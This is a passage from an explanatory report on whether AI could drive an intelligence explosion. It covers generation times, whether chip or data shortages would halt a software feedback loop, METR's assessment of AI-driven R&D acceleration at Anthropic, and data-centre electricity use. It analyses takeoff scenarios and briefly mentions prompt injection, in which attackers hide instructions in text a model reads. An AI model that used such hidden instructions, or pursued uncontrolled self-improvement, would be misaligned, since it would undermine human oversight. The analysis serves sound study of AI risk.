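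Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. A model can improve the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI better, and those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

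He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Human research first produces exponential growth. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the technology approaches a limit, which could be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

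A minimum generation time makes little difference to the early part of this process. In the accelerating case from the table, ten doublings took 31 months. If no doubling can take less than three months, they take 37. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite at month 38, but it has still grown a thousandfold by then and continues to grow 16-fold a year. Ord's argument is therefore a strong objection to a literal singularity, but it does little to answer the worry that progress could be too fast to manage.

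This changes what people should look for. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, then under many economists' models, that would be a sign that a singularity was coming. But if the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year and would never become infinite. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their generations take, especially the main stages of training.

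How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the measure. Chess programs appear to improve at a steady rate on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. An infinite time horizon would not be a sign of unlimited intelligence, because an AI that never failed at a certain kind of computer task would have one even if it lacked creativity or could not learn from experience.

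Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, unless we assume the same equation will continue to hold. A loop can be weak now and strong later, or the reverse. He still counts a measured return above one as evidence for an explosion, and a return below one as evidence against it. But estimates are noisy, and current estimates of r lie near one, where small differences in r greatly change the outcome.

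## Whether a shortage of computing power or data would stop the loop

The standard model measures research effort by the number of researchers. But researchers have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training or running a model on chips. In a software loop, better software can keep adding automated researchers, but the computing power they share for experiments stays the same.

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its R&D computing power for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments and other runs that didn't directly shape a public product.

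More efficient algorithms don't necessarily relieve a shortage of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run ten experiments a month at the size of its best model, and someone finds a way to train with half the computation. The laboratory could now run twenty experiments a month on models as good as the old one, but it will probably train a stronger model on the same chips instead. A full-size test of the next idea then takes as much computation as before, so the laboratory can still run only ten a month. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the evidence on computing power mixed.

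### How far labour can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, which Jones uses for tasks in the economy, can also describe how easily research labour makes up for a lack of chips. Suppose AI increases research labour 100-fold, the stock of chips stays fixed, and labour and chips have equal weight in research. The standard formula then gives very different results depending on the elasticity:

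| Elasticity | Research output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

If the elasticity is below one, the shortage of chips eventually stops research from growing, no matter how many automated researchers there are or how capable they become. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improved, but in most fields they have become harder to find.

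The limit can still be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Progress would stop accelerating at that speed, but a year's progress at today's pace would take less than two weeks.

An elasticity of exactly one removes the limit but makes the loop much weaker. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which experiments have two-thirds of the weight and labour has one-third. Doubling the number of automated researchers then increases research by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns to research to about a third, so the loop sustains itself only if r is above three. The estimates of r in the previous section run from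 about 0.4 to 2, all too low. The standard model's threshold of r above one is sufficient only if labour can replace chips more easily than this.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

When Davidson wrote his essay, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt, based on how companies respond to prices. If computation becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with chips will buy much more computation per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy hardly any more.

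They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated the elasticity in two ways:

- **Research needs computation.** Here the size of the experiments doesn't matter. The elasticity comes out at 2.58, so labour can easily replace chips.
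- **Research needs experiments near the size of the best models.** As those models grow, each experiment takes more computation. The elasticity comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computation became much cheaper while the largest training runs grew even faster. Suppose that wages double, the price of computation falls by 90%, the largest runs grow a thousandfold, and a company starts spending a larger share of its budget on chips. Relative to wages, computation is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-size experiment is 50 times more expensive. If the company's research depends on the amount of computation, it has shifted spending towards something that became cheaper, which suggests that chips and staff can replace each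 other. If its research depends on full-size experiments, it is spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that it could not use staff instead.

We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs that year. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how companies divide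 their computing power.

Whitfill and Wu also point out a problem with the simpler description. If only the amount of computation mattered, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated research computing from the size of those same training runs.

The high estimate is also less stable than the low one. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one means that labour could not replace chips without limit. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

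A more recent calibration also leaves the question open. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI progress into efficiency, which lets more automated researchers run on the same chips, and capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. He borrows an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks from an economic model by Epoch AI, with a range of 0 to 0.83. Even though all these values are below one, an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations because AI keeps taking over tasks from people.

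AI can learn to do a researcher's job, but it still needs chips to run experiments. It can reduce that need only by finding experiments that take less computation. Tadepalli explicitly leaves experiments out of his model. Including them would probably reduce the 49% figure, which he says isn't a probability.

### Getting more from the same chips

History gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity is very low. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working at the frontier of AI research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the elasticity had been 0.5 at the start of that period, with equal weights on computing power and staff, the extra chips could at most have doubled the research done by any given number of staff, and companies would have wasted nearly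 all the money they spent on them.

Davidson found this persuasive if research simply needs computation, and concluded that the elasticity is probably above 0.83 in that case. He found it less persuasive if research needs experiments near the size of the best models. Those models grew enormously over the same period, so 100 million times the computing power did not allow 100 million times as many full-size experiments.

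Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test one-thousandth the size of a full training run accurately predicts the full run's result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full run. Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve such predictions. But a single thousandfold saving only postpones the shortage, because the tests have to keep getting smaller if the number of automated researchers keeps doubling.

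Small tests may also miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and confirm. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so a laboratory limited to small runs might have dismissed it. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that past estimates of r may be too high for a software loop, because researchers made the gains behind those estimates while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and might have made fewer without that growth.

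Another way to save chips is to choose experiments better. Suppose one in 20 of the ideas a laboratory tests works. If AI raised that to one in five, the same chips would produce four times as many successes. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its models from 2025. Better choices have a limit too, since even perfect judgement could increase the number of successes only 20-fold in this example. To go further, AI would have to think of ideas that each bring a larger improvement.

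Some improvements don't require a large training run. A programmer can time a faster piece of code in minutes, and a laboratory can improve an existing model with further training instead of training a new one, which can take three months or more. These gains are often small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Hundreds of such gains would add up, but each leaves less waste to remove.

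These methods make it unlikely that a shortage of chips would stop the loop as soon as AI automates research, but none of them shows that the loop could continue indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect roughly this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models progress with the computing power for experiments held constant. They give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten. An acceleration of that size would be dramatic even if it later faded. It could also pay for more chips, though factories and power supplies would then limit the pace.

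### Data and feedback

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way around this by putting a model in a training environment, a set of automatically scored tasks, where it learns from its own successful attempts.

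AI research suits this method fairly well, as Patel argues. An AI lab produces its own feedback by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of data is largely a shortage of chips. In biology, by contrast, an agent may have to wait for cells to grow, and the result may be unclear.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks a lack of data would slow AI research too. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that researchers rely on skills nobody has written down, such as judging which ideas are promising and coordinating dozens of projects. The problem is worse for the hardware loop. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI companies would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects delays like these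 to stretch the takeoff over several more years.

People who build training environments describe a similar problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes them for several leading AI companies. Some of his environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. To design these tasks, he needs people who are very good at such attacks, and he can hire only so many. He warns that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop".

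Davidson is more optimistic. He argues that far more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If automated researchers discovered how to do it, they could train AI mostly in digital environments and use a small amount of real-world data to check the result. He also points to the money available, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. This second argument is weaker, because money can't buy records of experience that nobody has had yet. The comparison with a teenager does show that more efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to discover.

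AI could also build the environments itself. Transformer quotes Patel as suspecting that every skill will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work, but he is more hopeful in his later essays that automated researchers could supply what training needs, since most past gains from data came from filtering and generating text. Cunningham and colleagues likewise suggest that AI could help design future environments, but they think companies can probably make the improvement from filtering text only once.

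The difficulty is in scoring the answers. An AI can write 10,000 programming exercises, and a computer can run the answers to see which ones work. The AI can write 10,000 accounting exercises just as quickly, but if it misunderstands a tax rule, it will reward wrong answers and pass the mistake on to its successor, however many exercises it writes. An accountant could check a sample of 200, so the work would still need experts, but far fewer than it does now. Even an expert can't immediately score an answer that takes years to prove right or wrong, such as a drug meant to slow ageing.

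A shortage of data is therefore more likely to keep the gains inside the laboratory than to stop AI from improving its own software. This would not hold if Reed is right that AI research itself depends on judgement that models can learn only from long experience.

### An experiment that would tell

AI companies could measure how well labour replaces computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams different computing budgets at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

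The size of the change matters a great deal. With equal weights, the formula predicts the following research output, compared with a team that has its usual staff and chips:

| Elasticity | Half the chips | A tenth of the chips | A tenth of the chips and 100 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 27 times |

Halving a team's chips would reveal almost nothing, because the three predictions for that case are so close that chance could hide the difference. Cutting the team's chips to a tenth and adding many agents would separate the predictions clearly. The company would also have to test the teams' discoveries in a full-size training run, because a team with few chips could otherwise look productive by finding improvements that work only in small models.

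A similar test would work for data. A company could train one copy of a model in environments built by AI and another in environments built by experts. It could then give both copies the same real work, such as a month of a firm's accounts, and have accountants grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the copies did equally well across many professions, the shortage of experts that McIntyre describes would no longer be a serious obstacle.

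## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If a shortage of chips or data were already holding the software loop back, a company that relies heavily on AI for its research should not be progressing much faster than before. METR checked this from inside one such company, Anthropic, in autumn 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can check very little of it.

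### What METR did

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, along with data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

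In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. According to the newsletter essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. The newsletter essay says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

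METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR, which also considered the evidence Anthropic removed, would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

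The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, possibly because Anthropic was catching up, as Naam suggests. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 12 points a year before October 2025, its rivals' models gained 16, and all of them now gain 22. Anthropic's pace would then be 1.8 times what it was, but its rivals' pace would be less than 1.4 times what it was. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later change look bigger.

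Alternatively, the comparison may miss some of the rivals' progress. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and those scores made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. If other companies have similar models that METR has not seen, the figure of 1.4 is too low.

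The case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker without the unreleased models. The newsletter essay concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old pace. A jump and a lasting acceleration both put the latest model above the old trend, so telling them apart requires seeing whether later models keep improving faster than before or return to about the old pace.

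The newest models continued the faster trend. The system card (the technical report published with a model) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. This is good evidence against a single jump, but it depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test freely. Lorica notes that even METR's access to them was restricted.

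The index also covers only part of what AI can do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the journalists Chan and Huamani, describes well-specified tasks as those that can be graded automatically or by a language model. Progress on these may be faster than on messier work, and METR warns that this could make the index overestimate the acceleration. But METR also saw signs that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice, so we can't assume the true figure is lower.

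Anthropic says it removed the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would give others a "roadmap". This concern is reasonable if the acceleration is real. The cuts also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement much more than METR thinks is ideal.

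The removed evidence may not make the case stronger. According to the newsletter essay, METR implies that it published only the part of the argument it was allowed to make. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause, so that claim is much harder to evaluate than the change in the index.

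The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace was 1 a year earlier and is 1.9 now, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.18, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than 1.9 times.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that models' time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that. AI could do little research on its own in 2024, so it probably didn't cause most of that acceleration. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable part of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. A new training method can therefore produce several years of faster progress without any feedback loop. METR thinks that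 something similar doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but its main reason is in the part nobody else can read.

Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its staff's use of AI in each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that no area had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

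If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research work would go only 1.35 times as fast. For all of it to go ten times as fast, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. Any very large gain must therefore come mostly from work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

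The amount of code has grown much faster than the pace of progress. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. An AI may write 800 lines where a careful engineer would have written 200, and more code doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish.

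Anthropic staff give even higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the sample size and framing of a different staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

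### Cotra's tenfold estimate

METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much faster the researchers worked. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence, tries to infer the second from the first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that AI may be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Her argument has three steps:

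1. **Software has to speed up more than overall progress does.** If training computation grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the acceleration. Cotra estimates that software progress is about two to three times as fast.
2. **Labour has to speed up more than software does.** Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and the supply of chips stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software, or about four to nine times.
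3. **Ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.** After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so they need an even larger gain to keep up the pace. Cotra puts it at about ten times, but calls this very uncertain.

She compares the result to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work in one. Adding nine colleagues per researcher would achieve much less. She suspects that no amount of hiring could have produced such a speed-up at Anthropic.

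The first step is sound if the index tracks effective compute. Suppose training computation and software efficiency each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. If training computation still only triples, software efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which used to take three years.

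But the calculation should count only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. The following table uses METR's tentative 80% and assumes that software and training computation used to contribute equally. It covers the first two steps:

| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI | AI's effect on software progress | Gain in labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
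| 1.4 times | 1.08 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 | 2.1 times | 4.2 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |

METR's central estimate therefore implies a roughly fourfold gain, at the bottom of Cotra's range. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, AI needs to make researchers' work only slightly more than twice as fast, which is still a large effect but far below the 12 times that staff reported.

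The second step depends on how well labour can replace chips. If labour has one-third of the weight in research instead of half, a two- to threefold gain in software requires 8 to 27 times the labour. If the two have equal weight but an elasticity of 2, so that labour replaces chips fairly easily, three to six times the labour is enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research. METR's result is therefore some evidence against an elasticity that low, unless AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

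More chips for experiments would also reduce the gain needed from labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but computation for experiments is separate. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as it would have had on its old trend, the 4.2 times in the table would fall to 2.1. The published evidence doesn't show how its supply of those chips has changed.

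The third step makes the biggest difference over time. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and AI then makes software progress twice as fast. If r is one, the needed gain in labour starts at four times, then rises to about eight times after four months, Cotra's ten after about five months, and 36 after a year. If r is two, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly, and the gain needed after a year is only 12 times.

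This is a problem for any explanation in which AI alone has kept Anthropic's pace doubled since October 2025 and r is about one. Nobody claims that AI makes its researchers 36 times as productive. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 solves only part of the problem, because ideas get harder to find regardless of what speeds up progress.

There are at least two possible explanations. One is that r is well above one, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely after full automation. The other is that Anthropic found a new set of fairly easy improvements, perhaps in reinforcement learning or by adopting methods its rivals already used, which would be a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe. The published data fit both.

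Cotra also notes that her estimate is close to what staff report. This agreement is weak support, since METR gives those reports little weight and her estimate could easily be a few times higher or lower. Anthropic could provide more persuasive evidence by comparing similar projects done with and without its newest models.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

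Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and found no sustained doubling. By early November, it was saying in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in a filing that it met the threshold on the basis of the models it expects to build.

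In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

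Cotra goes further and argues that METR's findings show Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether they do depends on the policy's wording. METR's figure of 1.9 is slightly below two, and it compares the present with the average pace over a period, which may be lower than the fastest sustained pace. It also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. But the policy requires only a plausible link to AI and counts progress that the company expects, so the November filing is consistent with METR's evidence even if Anthropic's progress had not quite doubled by October.

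The filing is a company's judgement about its own future models, so it adds little independent evidence that progress has doubled. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. That analysis will be most useful if it gives the scores and dates behind the estimate, so others can try different baselines.

### Evidence from other companies

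OpenAI's data show a smaller change. Its models gain only about a sixth more points a year than Epoch AI estimates for the whole field, even though its agents now complete far more of the longer research tasks without help. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of tasks agents complete if people still have to choose the experiments and wait for chips.

Naam finds that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. He argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers. METR identifies the same weakness in Anthropic's index.

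Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The strongest evidence for acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic, while much of the strongest evidence against it comes from other companies. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or the two kinds of data may measure different things. A company's models can improve quickly on an index while its agents still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised.

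Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even perfect tests of public models would only partly show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because they would miss models that companies use only internally. METR would need similar access at OpenAI or Google to find out whether Anthropic is unusual.

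### Whether the speed-up is compounding

A doubled pace would become an intelligence explosion only if AI kept increasing it. Cotra thinks a reasonable default assumption is that AI will help researchers more and more as it improves. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's published estimate compares one period with another, so it can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. The figure could be 1.9 whether the pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed the same or rose steadily all year. METR does mention evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and says it may have given this evidence too little weight.

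The doubling of self-reported productivity within a few months may not mean that AI progress is compounding. If r is one and software efficiency used to triple every year, the gain in research labour must double about every four months just to keep software progress at twice its old pace. Staff could report ever larger gains while the pace of model improvement stayed the same. If r is two, a doubling every four months would be more than enough, and progress would speed up.

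The automation index has a similar limitation. The newsletter essay quotes an extrapolation by the researcher Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this hard to dismiss. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, and the remaining work probably includes the judgement about research directions that Reed thinks models will learn slowly. Even if the extrapolation is right, it doesn't predict how fast progress will be once AI is doing the research.

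METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop progress within 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips is about to end the acceleration. However, METR changed its view several times as it received more detailed information and has little confidence in its current one. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind METR's current view.

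The next few models should be more informative. In the earlier example, Anthropic's models gained 12 points a year before October 2025 and 23 points in the following year. Another 11 or 12 points over the next six months would mean the pace was holding steady, while 17 points would suggest it was still rising. Six months may be too short to tell the difference, since METR's interval was still 1.5 to 2.8 with a full year of data. Researchers would also need to check whether the company had bought more chips or changed its training methods in the meantime.

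Data on the time between generations would help too. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These dates don't show how long each generation took, because the training runs may have overlapped and some may have improved an existing model instead of starting a new one. If Anthropic published when work on each model began and which earlier models helped build it, outsiders could see whether the cycle Ord describes is getting shorter.

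## How much electricity rapid AI progress would need

METR found no shortage of computing power that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year. Computing runs on electricity, so rapid AI progress could strain energy systems even before it has much effect outside AI laboratories.

### Power and energy

News reports about AI and electricity often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, in watt-hours. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. For data centres, the usual units are the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), a trillion watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that constantly draws one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year.

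The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. In November 2026 the agency raised its 2030 projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

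| Year | Energy used by all data centres | Average power | Share of world electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | About 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 1.5% to 1.7% |
| 2030, April 2026 projection | 950 TWh | 108 GW | About 3% |
| 2030, November 2026 projection | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | About 3% |

The share for 2025 is 1.5% when measured against world generation, which was 32,402 TWh according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). It is 1.7% when measured against world consumption, which Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) gives as 28,600 TWh. Consumption is lower because power stations use some of the electricity themselves and power lines lose some.

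The average of 55 GW is less than half the capacity of the world's data centres, which TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports as about 120 GW. Operators fill a new data centre with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first. A newly announced one-gigawatt data centre may therefore use only about half a gigawatt on average.

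Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand that the IEA expects up to 2030. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings added more to demand in 2025 than data centres did. But data centres cluster together, and in some of the states and cities that host many of them, they already use 20% to 30% of the electricity. In the United States as a whole, the IEA expected in its 2025 report that they would cause almost half of the growth in demand by 2030, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*.

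### How much of it is AI

Nobody directly measures how much of data centres' electricity goes to AI. The IEA counts consumption at "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so its figures leave out AI that runs in ordinary data centres. Consumption at these AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. These figures imply that the sites used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of all data-centre electricity, and that their share would rise to about half by 2030.

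The IEA's 2025 report projected that this consumption would more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. The newer projection of a tripling is no lower, because it starts a year later, after consumption had already risen 50%. From that point, slightly less than a tripling would meet the older projection.

Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If AI-focused sites instead kept growing at 50% a year, they would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, and all data centres would use about 1,600 TWh, nearly 5% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects slower growth because it thinks shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment will continue for several years.

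### Training models and running them

Training a model takes a lot of power in one place for weeks or months. Running it, or inference, takes a little each time someone uses it and can happen in many places.

A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 0.24 terawatt-hours. OpenAI says an average ChatGPT query takes 0.34 watt-hours, and people sent about 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025. At that rate, answering ChatGPT's users for nine months would take about as much energy as the training run.

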